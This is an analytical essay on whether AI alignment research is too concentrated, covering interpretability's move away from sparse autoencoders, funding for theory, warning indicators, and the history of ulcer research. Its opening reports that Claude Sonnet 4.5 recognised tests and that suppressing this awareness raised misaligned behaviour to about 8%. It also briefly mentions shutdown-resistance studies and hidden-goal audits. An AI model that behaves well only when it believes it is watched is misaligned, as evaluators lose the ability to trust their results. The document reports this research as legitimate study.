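By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a change described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of very capable AI and looks for a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

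Its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not beat it, despite years of work on them by many people.

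Researchers elsewhere moved only part of the way. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents do this kind of work, and lists Anthropic studies alongside DeepMind's. The review's estimate for sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, was still higher. The two groups overlap, and some people still use SAEs but for different purposes. In one of the listed Anthropic studies, researchers tried to discover a model's hidden goal, and DeepMind's team counts that as a task where SAEs were useful. Unlike DeepMind's team, Lindsey's explores whatever looks interesting and uses measurable tasks mainly as a check at the end.

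This episode is evidence against lock-in within interpretability. People had built tools, reputations and training projects around SAEs, and a leading team still changed its mind after about a year. But the team only had to replace one empirical method with another. Its members kept their employer and their models, and could use most of the same skills. They could also compare the two methods' scores on the same prompts, which isn't possible with a probe and a theorem about corrigibility.

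The way the team corrected itself also makes a move towards theory less likely. It wants work to pay off within about ten years and is sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones. Where good proxy tasks don't exist yet, it usually recommends waiting for more capable models. By that rule, researchers should wait to study how an AI would redesign itself until AIs do something similar. This makes sense if they will have time to study the problem once it appears, which many theorists doubt. The team would welcome a theoretical method such as singular learning theory if it demonstrably worked on an important task, but somebody else would have to fund it until then.

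This standard of proof has drawn two criticisms. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that interpretability requires extra resources, yet has to compete with methods that never look inside the model. Work then survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Both criticisms have some force, but SAE researchers had spent a year improving a measure of understanding without learning much about whether SAEs were useful. If the field dropped practical tests, it would need another way to notice when this was happening.

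### What makes it costly to leave

Moving from experiments to theory is harder than moving between experiments, for several reasons:

- Most companies have little theoretical alignment work, so a researcher who takes it up may have to exchange a salaried job for a temporary grant. There are exceptions. Arb Research lists a Causal Incentives Working Group at Google DeepMind, and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".
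- Skills carry over unevenly. DeepMind's team thinks interpretability researchers can use their habits of forming and testing hypotheses in many other areas of safety. Proving theorems about idealised agents takes years of mathematical training, which many of them don't have.
- Company researchers can study new models before anyone else and use private records of how they were trained. DeepMind's team credits part of Lindsey's success to this access. A theorist may not need it, but someone who gives it up can't easily come back to the experiments it made possible.
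- Mentors train their successors. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, working on the company's safety priorities, and over 65% of them have published the results. Some of them will presumably mentor the next group.
- Theorists have fewer places to publish. *An alignment journal: features and policies* says that workshops and online forums don't give authors the formal publications they need for an academic career.

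The availability of jobs and mentors probably limits changes of direction more than the cost of equipment does. Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, but the money already spent on them didn't stop DeepMind's team from shifting away from them. Jobs and mentors also affect people who haven't chosen a direction yet. These newcomers have no skills to abandon, but they still need someone to teach them and pay them.

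### New money and places for theory

Funders once helped move the field towards experiments. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects "working with deep learning systems", including interpretability, according to Good Ventures. Some recent funding is also available for theory.

The largest new source of funding is UK AISI's Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. It had £27 million (roughly $36 million) by February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants. That is about £450,000 per project. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. A separate British programme, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, has £59 million for work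 on AI with formal safety guarantees.

Only part of the £27 million goes to theory. AISI said in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately chosen areas the safety community underrates, and *Our priority research areas* lists them roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Benjamin Van Roy's Stanford project, a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned AI. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and limits on memory could help people control AI systems. Other grants combine mathematics with experiments. One funds Stanford physicists who want to make the results of training easier to predict and will test their method at scale.

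Over 800 people or teams applied, from 466 institutions, so about one application in thirteen succeeded. Even if most proposals were weak or empirical, a lack of interested researchers doesn't seem to limit this kind of work. AI companies are also willing to pay for some of it, apparently even when they wouldn't organise it themselves. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said in the UK government's announcement that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

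The money may not last, however. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who left a permanent job for a one-off grant would be taking a considerable risk.

Theorists also have more places to meet. About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference on mathematical alignment research in 2024, and ILIAD's announcement of the third, in August 2026, planned for 150 to 200. Tickets were free. After the first conference, ILIAD published nine workshop papers, but this took over eight months, partly because the organisers assigned reviewers at random and many had to judge work outside their field. For the second volume, they planned to pay about $200 per useful review. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces a peer-reviewed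 journal for foundational work, now in development, which would help theorists who need publications that universities recognise.

Training programmes are growing too. Iliad (2026), the organisation behind the conference, added three fellowship cohorts to the one that began in September. The October fellowship lasts 11 weeks and funds mentored work in applied mathematics for alignment. Iliad selects fellows by its estimate of their mathematical strength, so the programmes should attract mathematicians and physicists new to alignment much more than they help experienced machine-learning engineers change direction.

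The field also has at least one new employer. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus have founded Sequent, a nonprofit that will pursue several under-resourced approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. So far it has mostly brought together people who were already doing such work, but it could give others a place to do it.

### If AI does more of the research

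AI systems that do research could push the field toward either experiments or theory. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers. It concerned failures with measurable targets, which suit automation because a program can try many fixes and check which ones work. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, so proofs may become easy to produce as well.

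When AI speeds up one kind of work, people can become more useful on another. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, the best split was 74 on the more promising approach, A, and 26 on approach B. If AI lets each person on A do the work of ten, the best split becomes 48 on A and 52 on B, because A comes close to its limit with far fewer people. If AI speeds up B instead, the best split is 88 to 12. If both become ten times as fast, it is about 71 to 29, almost the same as at the start.

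On this simple model, automating experiments strengthens the case for moving people into theory. But individual researchers may have reasons to move into experimental work instead. Someone whose AI assistants can run ten times as many experiments can publish many more papers, and a company can improve its products faster. A field that rewards visible results could therefore become more concentrated on experiments just as adding people to that work becomes less useful.

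Programs that could easily prove theorems would help theorists with problems that are already stated precisely, such as the conjectures about self-trust from Demski and colleagues or ARC's conjecture about explanations. They would help much less with choosing what to prove. For example, Thorstad disputes the assumption that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its button. Proving a thousand more theorems from that assumption wouldn't make it any more plausible.

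Automation could also make it easier to switch in both directions. An engineer might ask an AI to prove a conjecture that would otherwise take years of training to attempt, and a mathematician might ask one to run an experiment. Both would still need the judgment to tell whether the result answered their question. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed how theorists could make their work more useful to empirical researchers. People who understood both sides would be especially valuable for that, and automation alone would not produce them.

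### The early field had less to give up

Early alignment researchers had little equipment and no commercial product to protect. Theorists who took up machine learning mainly had to learn new skills. They didn't have to leave a well-paid industry, and a growing one soon wanted to hire them. Researchers who move from experiments to theory today also have to learn new skills, but they often give up better pay, early access to models and a choice of future employers as well.

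Empirical researchers learn sooner that a method is failing. MIRI took nearly four years to give up on the programme it began in 2017, partly because it had few outside tests of its progress. DeepMind's team began to doubt SAEs after about a year. Good feedback makes it easier for researchers to leave a bad method, but they can't learn from it that they should be working on a question for which no such feedback exists.

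A larger field is also harder to shift. If about ten of 30 researchers were theorists in 2015, ten more would have raised theory's share from a third to a half. With 12 theorists among 604 people, it would take about 580 more theorists to reach a half. But hardly anyone is asking for that, and smaller changes need far fewer people. If 60 new people took up theory full time, its share would rise from 2% to about 11%, and nobody would have to leave an AI company. The Alignment Project has that many grants, though many of them pay for other kinds of research.

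Premise 4 is therefore false for changes between empirical methods, at least in interpretability. It is probably also false for a modest expansion of theory, which could happen through recruitment, much as the early field changed. It is more likely to be true for a shift that required hundreds of experienced people to leave company jobs. Nobody has tested that, because no evidence has yet persuaded most of them to leave.

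## How to detect too much concentration while it is happening

By the end of 2018, readers of MIRI's and Open Philanthropy's publications could have listed several warning signs about agent foundations, but it was much harder to tell whether the research programme was mistaken or just young. MIRI had done full-time technical research only since 2013, and most of its researchers were recent hires, so even a good programme might have had little to show.

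### The warning signs by 2018

The best-documented sign is that outside experts were unconvinced. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy asked how much progress MIRI had made and whether the research would reduce the risk from AI if it succeeded. Doubts about relevance are a more useful sign than slow progress, because good young programmes are often slow too, and extra time doesn't help a programme that is solving the wrong problems. But Open Philanthropy was least sure of its verdict on relevance, and some of its advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable.

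MIRI also had little contact with other fields. Open Philanthropy worried about MIRI's limited engagement with academia, and struggled to find a qualified outside reviewer for a paper on machine-checked proofs. Yet that paper impressed its reviewer the most of those reviewed, so a shortage of qualified readers didn't mean the work was bad. Citations from other fields would have been a more objective measure, but they arrive slowly. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They estimate that in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually joins the most-cited 0.1% typically takes nine years to reach that rank. MIRI's 2014 agenda could have been excellent and still had few citations by 2018.

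A third sign was that MIRI's researchers shared premises they seldom tested, chiefly that aligning AI built with existing methods would require much better theory. Young research programmes often rest on untested premises, but their researchers can plan to test them. MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda might have shown how far researchers could get with existing methods, so MIRI's later decision to give it a lower priority was a worse sign than the premise itself. The sceptics had an untested premise too. Open Philanthropy thought safety research would work best when closely tied to cutting-edge AI, and said this was mainly its own and its advisers' intuition.

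The funder, Open Philanthropy, set the clearest condition for stopping. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years, and to renew its support then, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the theory, impressive machine-learning results, or some other new benefit. Almost anything could have met the last condition. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant after 14 months, at two and a half times the yearly amount, largely because of one enthusiastic review. For the next renewal, in February 2019, it listed a committee as the investigator, whereas a programme officer had led the 2016 investigation.

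In 2016, MIRI could have named the open problems it expected to solve by 2018 and said what it would conclude if it didn't solve them. A condition that precise could later have shown whether its programme was mistaken or just young. Not having set one doesn't show that a programme is mistaken, since many good programmes never do.

Unpublished results were the most misleading sign. Two of the five results that MIRI submitted in 2016 were unpublished. No external reviewer saw one of them, logical induction, because MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. It later won over the enthusiastic reviewer. Anyone who counted secrecy against MIRI in 2016 would have marked down some of its best work, which MIRI hadn't finished writing up. Under the policy MIRI announced in 2018, finished work would usually stay private too, which left outsiders with no good way to distinguish success from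 failure.

In 2018 these signs justified closer scrutiny of MIRI, but they didn't show that its research was mistaken. They also concerned only one institute, and by September 2016, as MIRI noted, Open Philanthropy was also funding Stuart Russell, the economist Robin Hanson and the Future of Life Institute. Judging whether a whole field is too concentrated requires broader measures.

### Six indicators and their readings

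The table gives rough readings of six possible indicators for both periods:

| Indicator | 2015–2018 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newcomers entering one approach | No count | At least 92% outside theory since 2022 |
| Effective number of approaches | 1.8, dividing theory from everything else | 1.04 on the same split, 9.9 on the finest |
| Whether researchers have independent reasons | Few sources of ideas within MIRI | Unknown |
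| Whether critics have funding | Yes, for rival approaches | Yes, for rivals, but technical critiques are rare |
| Whether programmes say what would make them stop | One vague condition, from a funder | Some teams do for individual projects |
| Whether several methods rest on one assumption | Much theory assumed idealised agents | Most methods assume future AI will resemble today's |

Newcomers' choices give an earlier warning than the make-up of the whole field, because experienced researchers change direction slowly. Funders could count first jobs, grants and fellowship places in each research area every year. Existing headcounts only set an upper limit on theorists' share of newcomers. The field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to 604 FTEs, so at least 300 are new. Even if all 23 theorists, on the wider definition, had joined since 2022, they would make up less than 8% of the newcomers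 who stayed.

That figure leaves out everyone who tried theory and gave up, as Alice gives up on a hard problem in *The Field of AI Alignment*. To count them, an observer would need to record which approach people start with and which one they are working on two or three years later. Even then, people who move into one approach in large numbers could be following a fashion or responding sensibly to a method that works.

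An observer should calculate the **effective number** with several sets of categories, and check whether the categories have changed. *Methodology*, a page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, explains that the 2024 edition divided the field mainly into control and understanding. The 2025 edition separates methods that look inside a model from those that don't, and gives evaluations their own section. It also has about 800 links, up from about 300, partly because the reviewers searched harder. The field could therefore look more diverse in 2025 without having changed. To compare the two years, someone would have to sort the 2024 work into the 2025 categories.

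In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans measure how independent papers on the same claim are of one another. For each pair of papers, they divide the number of shared authors by the total number of different authors. They then average this over all pairs and subtract the average from 1, so a score of 1 means that no two papers share an author, and 0 means that every paper has the same authors. They calculate similar scores for methods and for the earlier work that the papers cite.

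They then checked published claims about how drugs affect genes against a large set of automized experiments. Papers that shared an author agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers that did not. Claims from the most centralised communities, where a few people had written most of the papers, had 64% lower odds of replicating than claims from the least centralised. This is only a correlation, and it concerns whether results are reliable, not whether researchers chose the right questions.

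The author score can also greatly overstate how independent papers are. The four MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers score 0.90 because only two of the six pairs share any authors, yet all four belonged to a single agenda. Separate teams at Palisade and Google DeepMind studied shutdown, but DeepMind adapted Palisade's test, so their methods overlapped heavily. A better check is to ask researchers why they chose an approach and trace where those reasons came from.

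An observer could measure how much money goes to people who doubt the leading approach and how many detailed critiques they publish. The Shallow Review looked for critiques of each agenda and, according to *Methodology*, found technical ones "somewhat rare", though it probably missed many. Money for rival approaches doesn't necessarily fund criticism, since a theorist with a generous grant may never read an interpretability paper closely. Some of the best criticism comes from researchers who work on the approach they criticize, as when DeepMind's interpretability team published its evidence against sparse autoencoders.

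**Stopping conditions.** An outsider can check whether a programme has named a result, a date and what it will do if it falls short. This check favours work that produces quick, measurable results. DeepMind's interpretability team can judge an idea after two weeks, but nobody could sensibly judge a theory of self-modifying agents that fast. For theory, the condition might be whether outsiders have found a use for a definition after five years, or whether a central conjecture has turned out to be false.

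Someone could measure how much the field relies on shared assumptions by listing what each approach needs to be true and counting the researchers who depend on each assumption. A high count shows how much the field would lose if the assumption were false, but not how likely it is to be false. For example, if very capable AI turns out to resemble today's language models, the field will have been right to rely on that assumption.

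### Do popular topics crowd out better ones?

Some of the best evidence comes from biology, where researchers can compare what scientists studied with what there was to find. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) analysed millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*. They treated knowledge as a network that scientists gradually uncover, and found that most scientists stay close to well-known molecules. This probably helps their careers but slows discovery, especially in mature fields, where riskier and less repetitive experiments would uncover the network faster. Staying close to known results should slow a young field less, because much nearby is still undiscovered.

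*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) also finds that early choices shape later ones. Biomedical scientists make discoveries faster when the facts they combine were already close together in the network of citations. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) found that yeast biologists preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation, but also that they tended to study important subjects earlier. A subject can therefore be popular partly because it matters, and spreading researchers evenly across subjects would ignore their judgment about which ones are important.

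Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the next year's. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 when a field published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. They also measured the share of papers that displaced earlier work, meaning that later authors cited them instead of the papers they built on. This share fell from 49% to 13% as fields grew. They suggest that overloaded readers rely on work they already know, which pushes authors to tie their papers to it.

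*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* doesn't rule out other explanations for concentration in large fields. One is that a small field explores until it finds a few fruitful ideas and then grows because of them, so it ends up large and concentrated without having gone wrong. Size did have an effect beyond the passage of time, but this doesn't fully settle the question.

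Alignment is too small for overload to explain much of its concentration. If it produces about 800 papers and posts a year and grows by 20% annually, it will take around 14 years to reach 10,000 a year. But many empirical researchers also publish in mainstream machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. They therefore face the pressure of working in a large field, which theorists mostly avoid.

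### The ulcer case

Research on stomach ulcers is a standard example of a field giving up on the right answer too soon. In the usual story, doctors were divided over whether acid or bacteria caused ulcers until 1954, when the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. His method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant spiral bacteria, but doctors concentrated on acid for another three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers. They later won a Nobel Prize.

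Palmer gets too much blame in the usual story. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained "acid" or a related word. The search left out other languages and some papers they couldn't obtain, but it strongly suggests that most researchers had abandoned the bacterial explanation before Palmer's study.

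Researchers had understandable reasons for losing interest in the bacterial explanation of ulcers. Edward Rosenow had blamed the wrong bacteria and thought the infection started around the mouth, and other scientists couldn't repeat his experiments. Meanwhile, surgeons had begun cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid, which seemed to work, and doctors were increasingly interested in stress and personality. Palmer's study may have discouraged anyone from reviving the bacterial explanation, but it probably didn't cause the decline in interest.

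The case shows how the six indicators can fail. Doctors considered at least eight kinds of cause at various times, including anatomy, inherited traits and stress, so the effective number of theories might have looked high enough. But most treatments aimed to reduce acid. An observer would have had to count treatments to see how concentrated the field was. Independence wouldn't have been a reliable guide either. The scientists who failed to repeat Rosenow's experiments had good evidence against his theory, but it didn't rule out other bacteria.

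The mistake was also harder to notice because reducing acid helped patients, so doctors kept getting encouraging results while missing the main cause. Something similar could happen in alignment if post-training made models behave well in ordinary use without changing how they would behave with much more power.

More criticism might have helped. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and pointed out problems with the kind of stain that Palmer later used. Palmer cited their paper, but apparently nobody followed up on the warning. A small grant to repeat his study with another stain could have been very valuable.

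In that sample, about 2.5% of papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, close to theory's share of alignment research today. We can't tell from this whether theory is right, since most ideas with so little support probably deserve no more. Radomski and colleagues say that whole fields rarely abandon a better theory, and that disagreement usually persists. Besides ulcers, their main examples are Mendel's genetics and continental drift. There may be more cases, because historians can identify them only if somebody later revives the abandoned theory.

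### When the crowd is right

Rapid concentration can also be a good response to evidence. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about Chu and Evans's paper, gives deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as examples of methods that spread quickly because individual scientists or small labs could check that they worked.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, neural networks dominated computer vision. Newcomers rushed into one approach, the effective number of approaches fell, and many projects came to depend on the same assumption. All three indicators would have been false alarms. Unlike a fashion, the shift could be tested, because anyone with a suitable computer could train a network and compare it with older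 methods on the same images.

A method that is easy to try can spread quickly before researchers have properly tested whether it is useful, as sparse autoencoders did. Fast adoption is weaker evidence of usefulness in alignment than it was in deep learning, which had a test that measured what people wanted it to do. Alignment has no such test for systems much more capable than people.

How costly a false alarm is depends on what funders do about it. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, everyone works on approach A, and approach B may be either fairly promising, with a limit of 20% on its chance of success, or nearly hopeless, with a limit of 1%:

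| Response to the alarm | Chance of success if B is promising | Chance of success if B is nearly hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone on A | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Move 10 people to B | 58.6% | 54.2% |
| Move 50 people to B | 58.3% | 50.4% |

Moving ten people gains about four percentage points if B is promising and loses 0.3 if it isn't, so it is worth doing if the chance that B is promising is more than about 7%. Moving 50 people is worth doing only if that chance is at least slightly better than even. An unreliable alarm can therefore justify a small reserve for unpopular work, but not a reorganisation of the field. The case for moving ten people would be weaker if they were too few to achieve anything on B, or if they were the best researchers on A.

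### Attempts to fund diversity

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI were partly an experiment of this kind. It recommended about $6.9 million across three awards from 2016 to 2019, initially citing the diversity of problems and approaches as one reason. It was very unsure how much to give, and could see a case for any first grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, about what it expected to give some of the better academic researchers in the area.

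The money helped MIRI keep an unusual group of researchers, but much of their work went into a programme that Soares later said had largely failed. That failure isn't evidence that funding the programme was a mistake, because it was a long shot. The bigger problem is that MIRI kept most of its new results private, so other researchers could learn little from the ideas or the failure.

Funders could ask for confidential review when publication seems dangerous. Open Philanthropy had already done this in 2016, when MIRI presented logical induction to Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano, who each wrote a review. Regular reviews like these could have given MIRI's funder independent evidence about whether the private programme was making progress, though they wouldn't have let the rest of the field build on the work.

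Another approach is to train people to start new programmes. In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month paid fellowship in London that aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. The company explained its reasons that July in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), arguing that the field needed many more conceptual approaches and that existing mentors mostly steered newcomers towards a few established ones.

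Adam Shimi, who ran the fellowship, reviewed it in *What I Learned Running Refine* a few weeks after it ended. By his original standard, none of the five participants had succeeded. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing work. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they had written about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum.

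Shimi partly blamed recruitment. Refine had advertised mainly through effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and the programme had little chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate the difficulties of independent research. The programme could have spent more time on the state of the field and on finding flaws in participants' understanding of the alignment problem.

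Three months is very little time to develop a new research agenda, and the review came too early to show what the participants would do later. Refine also had no comparison group. So it is decent evidence that a brief programme with ordinary recruitment won't quickly produce radical new approaches, but weak evidence against trying for longer or recruiting more widely.

Conjecture did not plan a second cohort. Shimi said that creating new researchers left the hardest question, how to solve alignment, to somebody else, and he would rather work on it himself. He was also encouraged by the growth of MATS. A commenter pointed out that MATS, by contrast, matched each participant with a mentor and put less emphasis on original agendas. Shimi agreed that MATS probably wouldn't reach people with very different backgrounds. He thought another programme, PIBBSS, might, although it had struggled to include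 the social sciences.

Refine did meet one of the six indicators unusually well. It set a target in advance, reported missing it, and then stopped. This was much easier for a three-month programme with five participants than it would be for an institute with permanent staff.

Prizes might attract outsiders without asking them to change careers. In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would put any money beyond its operating needs into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, and would like to offer $5 million. A prize for a precisely stated problem would also give funders some evidence about interest in the work. If few people tried to win a large prize, the problem might be obscure or badly explained. If many capable people tried and failed, it would be harder to blame slow progress on a shortage of researchers.
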